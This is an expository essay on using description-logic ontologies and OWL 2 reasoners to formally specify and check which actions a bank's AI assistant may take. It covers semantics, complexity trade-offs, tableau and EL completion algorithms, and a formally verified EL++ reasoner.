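# Description-logic ontologies as checkable specifications of an AI assistant's domain

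## What a description-logic ontology is, and what it would specify

In computer science, an ontology is a document that sets out what kinds of things a subject area contains and how they relate, in a form that software can process. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) gives the usual definition, which is that an ontology is a specification of a conceptualization. A conceptualization consists of the objects and concepts that people take to exist in an area of interest and the relations among them. Description logics are a family of formal languages for writing ontologies. Each language defines exactly when a sentence in it is true, so a program called a reasoner can derive what follows from the sentences as well as look them up.

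Many ontologies are built to combine data from different sources. *An Introduction to Description Logic* (Baader, Horrocks and colleagues) lists applications in agriculture, astronomy, medicine, and oil and gas. An ontology might also state what an AI assistant may do, precisely enough that a program could check whether a given action is within the limits.

Businesses mostly keep such limits in ordinary prose. The airline and retail rules in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents built on language models, are also written in English. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that every agent receives these rules word for word in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. An agent that breaks a rule scores zero, even when the customer got what they asked for. During the conversation, though, whether a request falls within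 the rules depends on how the model reads them. With an ontology, a bank or an airline could hope to settle that question by proof, separately from the model.

### The language and its meaning

Description logics use three sorts of name, for individuals, concepts and roles. An individual is one particular thing, such as the customer Ana. A concept is a class of things, such as Refund. A role is a relation between two things, such as requestedBy, which links a request to the person who made it. In first-order logic, these names correspond to constants, one-place predicates and two-place predicates. Most description logics are decidable fragments of first-order logic (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, *A Description Logic Primer*, 2012). "Decidable" means that some algorithm always gives the correct answer in finite time.

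An ontology consists of sentences called axioms. General axioms, such as "every refund is an action", make up the TBox (T for terminology). Statements about particular individuals, such as "r1 is a refund", make up the ABox (A for assertions), and the two together form a knowledge base. According to *Description Logic*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, engineers usually write the TBox when they design a system and seldom change it, while the ABox holds facts that nobody knows until the system is running. A bank's lawyers could therefore read and approve the TBox once, even though each customer would bring a new ABox.

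| Notation | Name | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refund(r1) | concept assertion | r1 is a refund |
| requestedBy(r1, ana) | role assertion | Ana requested r1 |
| C ⊑ D | inclusion, or subsumption | every C is a D |
| C ≡ D | equivalence | the Cs are exactly the Ds |
| C ⊓ D | intersection | things that are both C and D |
| ∃R.C | existential restriction | things with an R-link to at least one C |
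| ⊥ | bottom | the class with nothing in it |
| K ⊨ α | entailment | α holds whenever all of K holds |

These symbols get their meaning from an interpretation I, which consists of a set of objects and a function that assigns one of those objects to each individual name, a subset of them to each concept name, and a set of pairs of them to each role name. The subset for Refund is written Refundᴵ. Longer expressions get their meaning from their parts. For example, (C ⊓ D)ᴵ is the overlap of Cᴵ and Dᴵ, and (∃R.C)ᴵ is the set of objects with an R-link to some object in Cᴵ. The inclusion C ⊑ D holds in I when Cᴵ is a subset of Dᴵ.

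A model of a knowledge base K is an interpretation in which every axiom of K holds. We can picture a model as one possible state of the world that fits the axioms, including the details they leave open. K is consistent if it has at least one model. K entails a statement α if α holds in every model of K, and a concept D subsumes a concept C if K entails C ⊑ D.

Under these definitions, an inconsistent knowledge base K entails every statement, true or false, because it has no models in which a statement could fail. Entailment is also monotonic, meaning that adding axioms never cancels a conclusion, because a new axiom can rule out models but never bring any back. A bank that wants to withdraw a permission therefore has to edit the existing axioms.

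### From KL-ONE to OWL

Early AI researchers stored knowledge in semantic networks, which are diagrams of labelled nodes and links, and in frames, which resemble forms with slots to fill in. The meaning of a link could depend on how a particular program used it. Researchers developed description logic to give such structures a precise semantics. Its first modelling languages date from the 1980s, and the best-known early system is KL-ONE.

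KL-ONE and its relatives tested subsumption by rewriting two descriptions into a standard form and comparing the forms piece by piece. This method was quick, but Baader and colleagues note that it is complete, meaning that it finds every valid conclusion, only for very inexpressive languages. An assistant's checker that used an incomplete method would sometimes fail to recognise a permitted refund. The builders of Classic, the first industrial-strength system, responded by restricting the language until reasoning was both fast and complete. In the early 1990s, Manfred Schmidt-Schauß and Gert Smolka instead used tableau algorithms, which search systematically for a model and remain complete for much richer languages. Some years later, the FaCT system showed that a well-optimised tableau algorithm could be practical.

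That line of work led to SROIQ, a very expressive description logic, and to the Web Ontology Language, OWL. The World Wide Web Consortium published OWL in 2004 and OWL 2 in October 2009. The main version of OWL 2 is based on SROIQ, with the addition of data types such as numbers and strings. (OWL users say "class" and "property" where logicians say "concept" and "role".) OWL 2 can express a spending limit such as "at most 100" because it lets modellers restrict a data value to a range. The textbook chapter *The Web Ontology Language OWL 2* notes that the 2004 language did not allow this.

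### A bank assistant that may issue small refunds

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that may refund small charges to customers who have proved who they are. Its TBox contains three axioms:

```
SmallRefund     ≡ Refund ⊓ ∃amount.[≤ 100]
PermittedAction ≡ SmallRefund ⊓ ∃requestedBy.VerifiedCustomer
Refund ⊓ InvestmentAdvice ⊑ ⊥
```

A small refund is a refund of at most 100. A permitted action is a small refund that a verified customer requested. No refund is investment advice.

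Ana, whose identity the bank has checked, asks for 80 euros back. The bank's systems add four facts to the ABox:

```
Refund(r1)
amount(r1, 80)
requestedBy(r1, ana)
VerifiedCustomer(ana)
```

To show that the knowledge base entails PermittedAction(r1), take any model of it whatever and follow r1 through the definitions.

1. The object that r1 names has an amount of 80. Since 80 is no more than 100, the object belongs to ∃amount.[≤ 100].
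2. It is also a refund, so it lies in the overlap that defines SmallRefund. It is a small refund.
3. It has a requestedBy link to Ana, who is a verified customer, so it belongs to ∃requestedBy.VerifiedCustomer.
4. It therefore lies in the overlap that defines PermittedAction.

Nothing in the argument depended on which model it started from. The conclusion holds in all of them, and that is what entailment requires.

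The proof depends on the ≡ in the bank's first axiom. If the bank had written ⊑ instead, a reasoner could infer that every small refund is a refund of at most 100, but not that r1 is a small refund.

The third axiom wasn't needed for r1, but it helps answer questions about the TBox as a whole. Every permitted action is a small refund, every small refund is a refund, and no refund is investment advice, so the TBox entails PermittedAction ⊓ InvestmentAdvice ⊑ ⊥. An auditor can learn this before the assistant serves any customers. If somebody later classifies r1 as InvestmentAdvice as well, the knowledge base becomes inconsistent. It then entails every statement, including that a 5,000-euro refund is permitted, so consistency has to be checked before anyone relies on what the knowledge base entails.

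Even three axioms can contain a mistake. The expression ∃amount.[≤ 100] covers anything with at least one amount of 100 or less. If a botched correction left r1 with two amounts, 80 and 5,000, a reasoner would still classify it as a small refund. A careful modeller would declare amount functional, meaning that nothing has more than one, and the reasoner would then detect the double entry as an inconsistency. The knowledge base also records the amount only as the number 80, without specifying euros.

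### What exists and what the assistant must do

A domain specification defines what exists in some area and which distinctions matter there. A large example from finance is EDM Council's *The Financial Industry Business Ontology*, written in OWL with contributions from Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and others. It defines the things of interest in financial business and the ways they can relate, but contains no instructions for an assistant. A behaviour specification sets out what a system must do, may do and must not do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", although it is written in English rather than as logical axioms.

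The software engineer Michael Jackson worked out the relation between the two. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, borrows a pair of terms from grammar. Indicative statements describe what is true of the world whatever the machine does, and optative statements express what someone wants the machine to bring about. Writing E for the facts about the environment, S for the specification of the machine and R for the customer's requirement, a developer has to show that

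```
E, S ⊢ R
```

that is, R follows from E and S together. Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor. The controller can only switch a motor and read sensors, so its specification is to run the motor upwards until the floor's sensor comes on, then cut the power. This works because of facts about the lift: the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the car in fact coasts 20 inches, a controller that follows its specification perfectly will strand people between floors.

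For the bank, R might be that only genuine customers get money back, and only in small sums. E would include the fact that people who pass the identity check are who they claim to be. S would specify when the assistant should issue a refund and when it should refuse. Of the three axioms, the one that separates refunds from advice is plainly part of E. The one for SmallRefund introduces a convenient abbreviation. The one for PermittedAction is harder to place, because it describes a class of actions but the name implies that they are allowed.

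The logic uses only the definition of PermittedAction. As Krötzsch and colleagues stress, the intended meaning of a name has no influence on the formal semantics, so every proof would still hold if PermittedAction were renamed Concept17 throughout. The four steps established only that r1 is a refund of at most 100 that a verified customer requested. The bank decided to allow such refunds, and the reader learns this from the English word "permitted", whose meaning the reasoner does not use.

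So the TBox forbids nothing. Suppose the assistant sends 5,000 euros to a stranger. Every axiom still holds; the payment is merely a refund that nobody can prove to be a PermittedAction. The obvious repair is to add an axiom that everything the assistant does is permitted:

```
AssistantAction ⊑ PermittedAction
```

This makes matters worse. Suppose the log shows that the assistant issued refund r3 but doesn't record who asked for it. A reasoner concludes from the new axiom that r3 is permitted, and hence that some verified customer requested it. The auditor wanted the missing record flagged, but the reasoner reports no error. Krötzsch and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an axiom that all sons are male and the fact that John is Julia's son. If John's sex were missing, a database constraint would report an error, while a description logic infers that he is male. They call this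 confusion a very common source of modelling errors. In Jackson's terms, the axiom was meant as a wish, but a description logic treats every axiom as a fact.

The prohibition has to be outside the ontology, in a rule for the surrounding software. Jackson gives the general form of such a rule: whenever some condition is true, do not permit some event to occur. For the bank, the condition is that the knowledge base does not entail PermittedAction(x), and the event is the assistant issuing x.

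A gate of that kind still leaves out duties. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries, describes two agents that file the same bank dispute, but only one gives the customer a required notice. Under US Regulation E, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so at the time and give the address where it should be sent. The two agents leave identical records, and a checker that tests only whether filing the dispute was permitted would pass both. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a banking task whose operating rules are to verify before acting and to take only permitted actions. PermittedAction covers the second rule fairly well, but the first concerns the order of events, which the three axioms do not represent.

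Researchers have long disagreed about whether an ontology can count as a specification. Gruber (2008), in *Ontology*, holds that it can, because a program that commits to an ontology must keep the statements in its inputs and outputs logically consistent with it. Aßmann, Zschaler and Wagner, in *Ontologies, Metamodels, and the Model-Driven Paradigm*, explicitly disagree with Gruber. They argue that an ontology is only descriptive, unlike a specification, which prescribes what engineers should build. Their reasons are that whatever an ontology leaves unstated remains unknown, and that two very different systems can satisfy the same ontology.

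Their argument would wrongly imply that a building code doesn't prescribe anything, since a code also leaves most of a house open. A better test is what people change when the ontology doesn't match the world. The bank would correct the axiom if it found a payment that was both a refund and investment advice, but it would correct the assistant if it found the 5,000 euros gone. By that test, one TBox can contain both descriptions and prescriptions, and the notation doesn't distinguish them. Gruber's requirement is too weak for this purpose, since the payment to the stranger is consistent with everything the bank wrote.

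### The claim and its five premises

The claim under test is that a description-logic ontology can make an assistant's intended scope of action explicit and let software verify it. Five things have to be true for that:

1. A decidable language is expressive enough for the domain.
2. A reasoner can settle the questions an auditor asks.
3. The axioms are true of the domain.
4. The ontology's terms can faithfully render what the assistant says and does.
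5. The assistant's owners can fix the boundary of permitted action in advance.

The bank's three axioms easily satisfy premise 1, but adding a rule that no refund may exceed the original charge would cause a problem, because the rule compares two numbers attached to the same case. Users of the first version of OWL complained that they could not express such comparisons, and OWL 2 still defines no standard way to write them. The bank's programmers could do the subtraction in ordinary code and pass the result to the ontology, but then the reasoner could not examine that part of the boundary.

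Premise 2 looks strong for questions like those above. We can check whether r1 is permitted, whether any permitted action could be investment advice, and whether the rules contradict one another by testing for entailment or consistency. Both are decidable in OWL 2's logic, though deciding them can take a lot of computing time.

A reasoner can neither support nor undermine premise 3. Jackson says that "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and even to the same speaker at different times. He also asks whether, for an airline, a cancelled flight is a flight. A bank can similarly ask whether a waived fee or a goodwill credit is a refund. Jackson proposes writing an informal rule for each basic term that says how to recognise the thing in the world, then defining all other terms from the basic ones. He adds that the rule will always be imperfect and only has to be good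 enough for the system's working life.

Premise 4 concerns the step from an event to its formal record. Jackson's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. An assistant's log could go wrong in the same way. If a chat contains the sentence "Your refund is on its way", a person or program has to judge whether the ABox should record it as a refund, a promise or a mistake before any proof begins.

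On premise 5, *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence on how hard it is to find out what a business wants from its assistant. The benchmark breaks finished customer-service policies into single checkable facts and scatters them over handbooks, call transcripts, spreadsheets and email threads. In some tasks, a simulated client reveals certain facts only when asked. AI systems had to build a working agent from this material in 53 tasks, 35 of them in banking. The best system, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, against 82.2% for an expert-written reference. The score reflects both how well the systems found the rules and how well they built the agents. But Shi and colleagues found that the systems searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, and delivered agents without asking the client questions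 that would have revealed missing requirements.

The set-up is somewhat encouraging for ontologists, since the policies broke down into separate facts that people could verify by hand. However, those policies were complete before the experiment started. A real bank may have no complete version to recover. Shi and colleagues say that a business's requirements emerge through questioning and change as the business changes.

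## What a reasoner can decide, and at what cost

A richer language covers more of the domain, but a reasoner may need far longer to work out what follows, and past a certain point no program can always find the answer. *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation* (Tobies, 2001) gives three criteria for a useful description logic system: the language must capture an interesting share of the domain, the system must answer in reasonable time, and its conclusions must be accurate. Accuracy requires at least soundness, meaning that every conclusion follows from the axioms. Completeness is also desirable, but it gets harder to achieve as the language gets richer.

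### Four languages

The richer languages need four more symbols. The symbol ⊤ stands for the class of everything, ¬C for everything that is not a C, and C ⊔ D for the things that are C or D or both. ∀R.C stands for the things whose R-links lead only to Cs. An action that nobody requested belongs to ∀requestedBy.VerifiedCustomer, because it has no requester who is not a verified customer.

| Language | What a modeller can write | OWL 2 version | Worst-case cost |
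|---|---|---|---|
| EL | ⊤, C ⊓ D, ∃R.C | OWL 2 EL, with additions | polynomial time |
| DL-Lite | A ⊑ B, A ⊑ ¬B, A ⊑ ∃R.B, ∃R.⊤ ⊑ A, inverse roles | OWL 2 QL | AC⁰ in the size of the data |
| ALC | EL plus ⊥, ¬C, C ⊔ D, ∀R.C | none of its own | ExpTime-complete |
| SROIQ | ALC plus counting, inverse roles, role chains, classes of named individuals | OWL 2 DL | N2ExpTime-complete |

The DL-Lite entry gives the complexity of answering queries. The other entries give the complexity of deciding subsumption with a general TBox, one that may contain an inclusion between any two expressions.

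Each time bound describes how running time grows with n, the size of the input, on the worst input of that size. A polynomial-time algorithm needs at most about nᶜ steps for some fixed c. An ExpTime algorithm may need about 2ⁿ steps, or 2 raised to some fixed power of n. An N2ExpTime algorithm may need roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The N stands for "nondeterministic", meaning that the bound applies to an imaginary machine that always guesses correctly, whereas a real computer has to try the guesses out.

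At n = 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024, so the two are nearly equal, but the doubly exponential figure, 2^(2ⁿ), already has 309 digits. At n = 20, n³ is 8,000, 2ⁿ is about a million, and 2^(2ⁿ) has more than 300,000 digits.

"Complete" has a second meaning here. A problem is ExpTime-complete if an exponential-time algorithm can solve it and it is as hard as any other problem such algorithms can solve. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve these problems, so better programming can make the worst cases in ALC rare but cannot remove them.

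AC⁰ is a much smaller class. Keet's *An Introduction to Ontology Engineering* (2018) explains it as the problems a machine could solve in constant time with polynomially many processors. A typical example is running a fixed query over a database. In DL-Lite, a reasoner can use the TBox to rewrite a query and then run it on an ordinary database, which would help an auditor with ten million log entries. If the TBox contains PermittedAction ⊑ SmallRefund and SmallRefund ⊑ Refund, a search for refunds becomes a search for anything recorded as a Refund, a SmallRefund or a PermittedAction.

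However, DL-Lite is too weak to express the bank's main definition. According to Keet's list of features, OWL 2 QL allows ⊓ and ∃R.C on the right of ⊑, but on the left it allows only a class name or an unqualified ∃R.⊤ (plus a similar form for data). The bank could therefore state that every permitted action is a small refund that a verified customer requested, but not that every such refund is permitted, which is the statement a gate needs. OWL 2 RL, a third profile, is designed for rule engines. It allows ∃ on the left but not on the right, so the bank could state what is sufficient for permission but not everything that permission implies.

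SROIQ allows both directions and much more, though it too forbids some combinations. In Keet's example, an ontologist can make hasIngredient transitive, so that the milk in a cake's butter counts as an ingredient of the cake, or can require a cake to have at least four edible ingredients. OWL 2 DL doesn't permit both for the same role. Some questions an auditor might ask are also harder than subsumption. A search for a customer with two refunds of the same charge is a conjunctive query, which looks for several linked things at once. Keet's 2018 table lists the decidability of answering such queries over full OWL 2 as unknown.

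### Proving that every permitted action is a refund

A tableau algorithm proves a subsumption by trying to build a counterexample and failing. To test PermittedAction ⊑ Refund, it starts with a hypothetical object x that is a permitted action but not a refund, then applies the bank's axioms to x.

```
1. PermittedAction(x)                    assumption
2. ¬Refund(x)                            assumption
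3. SmallRefund(x)                        from 1
4. (∃requestedBy.VerifiedCustomer)(x)    from 1
5. Refund(x)                             from 3
6. (∃amount.[≤ 100])(x)                  from 3
   Clash: lines 2 and 5
```

Lines 3 and 4 come from the definition of PermittedAction, and lines 5 and 6 from the definition of SmallRefund. Since x would have to be both a refund and not a refund, it cannot exist, and the subsumption holds.

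The converse question is more interesting. Is every small refund a permitted action?

```
1. SmallRefund(x)                        assumption
2. ¬PermittedAction(x)                   assumption
3. Refund(x)                             from 1
4. amount(x, v), with v ≤ 100            from 1
5. (¬SmallRefund ⊔ ∀requestedBy.¬VerifiedCustomer)(x)    from 2
   Branch a: ¬SmallRefund(x)             clash with line 1
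   Branch b: (∀requestedBy.¬VerifiedCustomer)(x)    no clash
```

Line 5 uses the rule that anything that is not both P and Q is either not P or not Q, so the algorithm has to try each possibility. Branch a contradicts line 1. Branch b leads to no contradiction, and the bank's third axiom adds only that x is not investment advice. The finished branch describes a possible situation, such as a refund of 80 that no verified customer requested. The answer is therefore no, and the example shows the auditor why.

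Keet works through a case in which the assumption creates a second object. A vegan is a person who eats only plants, and a vegetarian is a person who eats only plants or dairy. To test whether every vegan is a vegetarian, the reasoner assumes that some a is a vegan but not a vegetarian. Then either a is not a person, which clashes with a being a vegan, or a eats some b that is neither plant nor dairy. The second case also clashes, because a eats only plants and so b must be a plant. Since both cases clash, every vegan is a vegetarian.

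Much of the computation in ALC reasoning comes from branching. Each ⊔ can double the number of cases, so thirty independent choices give over a billion. In a general TBox, every inclusion C ⊑ D means that each object is ¬C or D, so each axiom can force a choice at each object. Axioms can also require new objects. If every employee has a manager who is also an employee, a naive algorithm will keep adding managers forever. Practical algorithms stop when a new object repeats the description of an earlier one.

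### Completion in EL

EL has neither ⊔ nor ¬, and a reasoner for it never has to split into cases. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) gives an algorithm that fills in two kinds of table. For each class X, the table S(X) lists classes known to contain every X. For each role r, the table R(r) lists pairs (X, Y) such that every X has an r-link to some Y. At the start, S(X) contains only X and ⊤, and R(r) is empty.

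Consider three axioms, with a possible reading for a bank:

```
A ⊑ ∃r.B     every card refund has a cardholder as a requester
B ⊑ C        every cardholder is a verified customer
∃r.C ⊑ D     anything with a verified customer as a requester is traceable
```

The algorithm derives A ⊑ D, that every card refund is traceable, in three steps.

1. A is in S(A), and A ⊑ ∃r.B is an axiom, so it adds (A, B) to R(r).
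2. B is in S(B), and B ⊑ C is an axiom, so it adds C to S(B).
3. The pair (A, B) is in R(r), C is in S(B), and ∃r.C ⊑ D is an axiom, so it adds D to S(A).

In a textbook version from Baader's lecture slides, a single rule derives A ⊑ D from A ⊑ ∃r.B, B ⊑ C and ∃r.C ⊑ D.

This takes polynomial time because each step adds an entry to a table, no step removes one, and the tables' maximum size grows polynomially with the size of the ontology. With 1,000 class names, the S tables can together hold about a million entries, and each role's table can hold at most about a million pairs. The algorithm must stop when it can add nothing more. Before it starts, it breaks long axioms into short ones by inventing names for their parts, which lengthens the ontology only in proportion to its original size.

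When the algorithm stops, the tables contain the answer to every subsumption question between named classes, whereas the tableau above answered only one. It is harder to prove that the tables miss no subsumptions. Baader, Brandt and Lutz argue that if D never appears in S(A), and the algorithm has found no contradiction, the finished tables can be turned into a model containing an A that is not a D. This argument later proved to have gaps.

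EL++ extends EL, and reasoning in it still takes polynomial time. It includes ⊥, so the bank can state that no refund is investment advice. It also includes role chains, classes that contain one named individual, and limited reasoning about numbers and strings.

### The bank's axioms and the OWL 2 EL profile

OWL 2 EL is the OWL standard's version of EL++. It does not support two features of the bank's ontology. The first is the limit of 100. Magka, Kazakov and Horrocks (2010), in *Tractable Extensions of the Description Logic EL with Numerical Datatypes*, point out that OWL 2 EL allows only equality on numbers. A modeller can write "an amount of exactly 80" but not "an amount of at most 100".

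The reason for the ban is that comparisons can reintroduce ⊔. Magka and colleagues give this example over the natural numbers:

```
A ⊑ ∃F.[< 2]
∃F.[= 1] ⊑ B
∃F.[= 0] ⊑ C
```

A natural number below 2 is 0 or 1, so every A is a B or a C, although none of the axioms contains ⊔. A reasoner then has to consider cases again. The same thing would happen if the bank defined large refunds as those above 100 alongside its small ones, because any refund with an amount would be small or large. Baader, Brandt and Lutz call a system of numbers and comparisons convex if, whenever facts about values imply an "or", they also imply one of its alternatives. They prove that subsumption is ExpTime-hard for EL with any system that isn't convex.

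A blanket ban is stricter than necessary, though. Magka and colleagues distinguish comparisons on the left of ⊑, which act as tests, from comparisons on the right, which state facts. The bank's definition of a small refund contains one of each:

```
Refund ⊓ ∃amount.[≤ 100] ⊑ SmallRefund
SmallRefund ⊑ Refund ⊓ ∃amount.[≤ 100]
```

They show that reasoning remains polynomial if all the tests are of the form "less than" or "at most", whatever comparisons the facts contain. The bank's single limit meets this condition. If the bank added LargeRefund, the tests would include both "at most" and "greater than", and the facts would have to be exact values such as "amount = 80" to keep reasoning polynomial. The bank would therefore have to drop the second line above and its counterpart for large refunds. A reasoner could still classify a refund of 80 as small, but if the facts stated only that a refund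 was small, it could no longer infer that the amount was at most 100.

In the paper's example, Panadol contains 500 mg of paracetamol per tablet, and no patient under six may have a prescription for more than 250 mg per tablet. The facts, including the patient's age of three, are exact values, and only the rule uses inequalities. The reasoner can conclude that no three-year-old may have a Panadol prescription. None of this is in the OWL 2 EL standard, so a bank that relied on it would need a reasoner built for the extension.

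The second feature that OWL 2 EL excludes is a functional requestedBy. An auditor might want each refund to have at most one requester, so that nobody can use another customer's verified status. Keet's list excludes functional roles between things but permits functional data properties, such as amount. Within the standard, at least, the bank can therefore keep the earlier safeguard against a refund with two amounts. Magka and colleagues left combining functional data properties with their wider set of comparisons to future work.

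Functional roles make reasoning harder because they introduce a form of ∀. If a refund has exactly one requester, then "some requester is verified" is equivalent to "every requester is verified". Baader, Brandt and Lutz use this equivalence to encode a language with ∀ that was already known to be ExpTime-complete, and so prove that EL with functional roles is also ExpTime-complete.

The bank may not get the errors it expects, because OWL doesn't assume that different names refer to different things. In one of Keet's exercises, a student who must take exactly two courses has three listed, and the reasoner concludes that two of the course names refer to the same course. Similarly, if requestedBy is functional and the log lists both Ana and Ben as requesters of r1, the reasoner concludes that Ana and Ben are the same person. It then treats Ben as verified because Ana is. The bank gets an error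 only if it has also stated that Ana and Ben are different people. Two amounts, 80 and 5,000, do produce an error, because OWL already treats them as different numbers.

With only three axioms, leaving the profile would make no noticeable difference, but the bank would lose a guarantee about how reasoning time grows with the ontology. Subsumption in EL with a functional role can take exponential time, and a general OWL 2 reasoner has only the N2ExpTime bound. Slow answers matter little when an auditor checks the TBox overnight. During a conversation, the gate would need a time limit, and the bank would have to decide what happens when the reasoner reaches it; the safe choice is to refuse the refund.

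The alternative is to stay inside the profile and have ordinary code test the amount and add SmallRefund(r1) to the ABox. Reasoning would be fast, but the reasoner could not check the limit of 100, just as it cannot check the comparison with the original charge.

### Undecidability and the argument over small languages

Some of the earliest systems allowed more than any reasoner could handle. Buchheit, Donini and Schaerf, in *Decidable Reasoning in Terminological Knowledge Representation Systems*, cite two proofs from 1989. Schmidt-Schauß showed that subsumption in KL-ONE is undecidable, and Patel-Schneider showed the same for NIKL, its successor. A program can still settle many pairs of descriptions, but on others it must run for ever, give up or make a mistake. (Adding time to a description logic can have the same effect: Keet mentions one temporal logic, DLR_US, that turned out to be undecidable.)

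One source of the trouble was a construct called a role-value map, which compares where two paths of roles lead. A bank could easily want one to express the sensible rule that a refund counts as safe if it goes to the account that paid the original charge. To test this, a reasoner has to follow one path from the refund to the receiving account and another from the refund through the charge to the paying account, then check that both end at the same place. Baader, Brandt and Lutz note that adding arbitrary role-value maps makes reasoning undecidable even in EL.

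EL++ keeps a restricted form, in which a modeller can state that one path always implies another:

```
reverses ∘ paidFrom ⊑ paidInto
```

Here ∘ joins two roles end to end. If a refund reverses a charge, and the charge was paid from some account, the refund goes into that account. This rule applies to all refunds, so it cannot be used to test whether a particular refund is safe. If the assistant sent the money elsewhere, the reasoner would add the correct account to the record as a second destination and report no error. The axiom that everything the assistant does is permitted has the same problem.

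Five years before the undecidability proofs, Brachman and Levesque (1984) warned in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* that the computational difficulty of inference was "perilously sensitive" to small changes in a language. Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that a trade-off between expressiveness and tractability explained differences between many existing systems. They recommended keeping the language small.

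*Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (Doyle and Patil, 1991) sets out the reasoning behind that recommendation before attacking it. The argument is that people can depend on a knowledge base only if its inferences are sound and complete, and that a general-purpose system must also be fast enough for the most critical applications, including those where lives are at stake. Such applications need a guaranteed worst-case speed, and parallel computers improve only the average. Unsound answers are useless, and if answers are incomplete, the system may draw fewer conclusions from a definition than its user would. The only remaining option is to leave out any construct that prevents polynomial-time classification.

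Doyle and Patil, who had long experience with NIKL, thought that restricting the language defeated the purpose of a general system. Users still need the concepts that the language leaves out, so they build their own mechanisms outside it, differently for each application, and may bring back the intractability. Or they enter a concept as a name with no definition, which Doyle and Patil call a fake primitive, and the reasoner can't recognise instances of it. SmallRefund would become a fake primitive in OWL 2 EL because the profile cannot express "at most 100", so an outside program would have to apply the label.

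They also object to using speed as the standard. For any guaranteed response time, some task will need a faster one, and the worst case is unusual. A forbidden construct might do no harm if modellers used it sparingly. They propose fully expressive languages, with reasoners that may leave some classifications incomplete and that compare the value of an answer with the computation it requires.

For a bank, the harm from an incomplete reasoner depends on what the reasoner must prove. If the gate releases a refund only when the reasoner proves that the refund is a PermittedAction, a sound but incomplete reasoner will sometimes block a legitimate refund, which annoys a customer but loses no money. If the bank instead defines ForbiddenAction and blocks only what the reasoner proves to be forbidden, a missed proof lets a forbidden payment through. Doyle and Patil's tolerance for incomplete answers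 is therefore reasonable in the first design but reckless in the second. Consistency checks carry the same danger as the second design, because a reasoner that misses a contradiction will report that the ontology is consistent.

System builders split along similar lines. According to Buchheit and colleagues, NIKL, LOOM and BACK had larger languages and incomplete reasoners, while KRYPTON and Classic had small languages that users supplemented with their own rules. Either way, users had to cope with missing inferences. Even Classic was complete only under a non-standard interpretation of individuals.

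Later results partly resolved the dispute. Baader, Brandt and Lutz explain that the search for tractable languages had started from ∀ because researchers had chosen to interpret the links in semantic networks as ∀. Reasoning in FL₀, the language with only ⊓ and ∀, is tractable without a TBox. With simple definitions it becomes coNP-complete, so it is believed to have no polynomial-time algorithm, and with general inclusions it becomes ExpTime-complete. By the mid-1990s most of the field had given up on tractability and was building optimised reasoners for expressive languages. EL, which has ∃ in place of ∀, remains polynomial in all three cases. Brachman and Levesque were right that small changes to a language matter enormously, but researchers had spent years on the less tractable of two similar languages.

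EL also turned out to be useful. Baader, Brandt and Lutz report that the medical terminology SNOMED uses it, and that the Gene Ontology needs only EL and one transitive role. Large parts of GALEN, another medical ontology, fit into EL with general inclusions and transitive roles, but the whole does not because it also contains functional and inverse roles. Klinov and Parsia (2013), in *Consequence-based Reasoning for Lightweight Description Logics*, report that Yevgeny Kazakov still classified full GALEN in a few seconds in 2009, using a method that derives consequences much as the EL algorithm does.

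That is good evidence that a large ontology need not be slow to reason over, and it suggests that a functional requestedBy might be harmless in practice. But an assistant's rules may not be as easy. Medical terminologies consist mainly of definitions that combine simpler classes with ⊓ and ∃, which EL handles well, while a bank's rules contain many limits, exceptions and comparisons between accounts. So a bank would have to time a reasoner on its own axioms, and repeat the test whenever it added a construct.

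### Who checks the reasoner?

A bank that replaces a language model's judgement with a proof is trusting the program that produces the proof, and such programs contain bugs. *VEL* (Ileri, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 competition in which widely used OWL reasoners gave different answers to the same queries, and the organisers had to settle the correct answers by majority vote.

Ileri and colleagues wrote a reasoner for EL++ and a proof of its correctness in Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only after checking that every step of its proof follows. Coq then translated the algorithm into a runnable program. They needed about eleven lines of proof for each line of definitions.

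The soundness half of Baader, Brandt and Lutz's published proof was verified without difficulty. The completeness half, which describes how to build a counterexample from the finished tables, contained two errors, found nineteen years after publication.

The first error concerned individuals with more than one name. When building the counterexample, the proof merges two classes if their tables contain the same named individual. It assumes that if P merges with Q, and Q merges with T, then P merges with T. Ileri and colleagues found a case where this fails:

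```
X ⊑ {b}
X ⊑ {c}
A ⊑ ∃r.X
```

Here {b} is the class that contains only b. Every X is both b and c, so if any X exists, b and c must be the same individual. The class X merges with {b} and with {c}. But the tables for {b} and {c} have no individual in common, because there might be no Xs, and then b and c may differ.

The original authors, Ileri and colleagues believe, had been thinking only of situations that contain at least one A, and therefore at least one X. That would have been reasonable, since A ⊑ B holds automatically when there are no As. But nothing in the algorithm enforced it. The repair adds one axiom before classification:

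```
{t} ⊑ ∃s.A
```

The names t and s are new. Since t exists and has an s-link to some A, at least one A must exist. Ileri and colleagues proved that this addition never changes the answer to whether A ⊑ B holds.

The second error concerned numbers and strings. The proof picked values for the counterexample that satisfied the right conditions within one system, such as the rational numbers, but didn't rule out those values also satisfying unwanted conditions from another system. Ileri and colleagues fixed this by restating the lemma to cover all the systems together. They also had to require that different systems use different names for their conditions.

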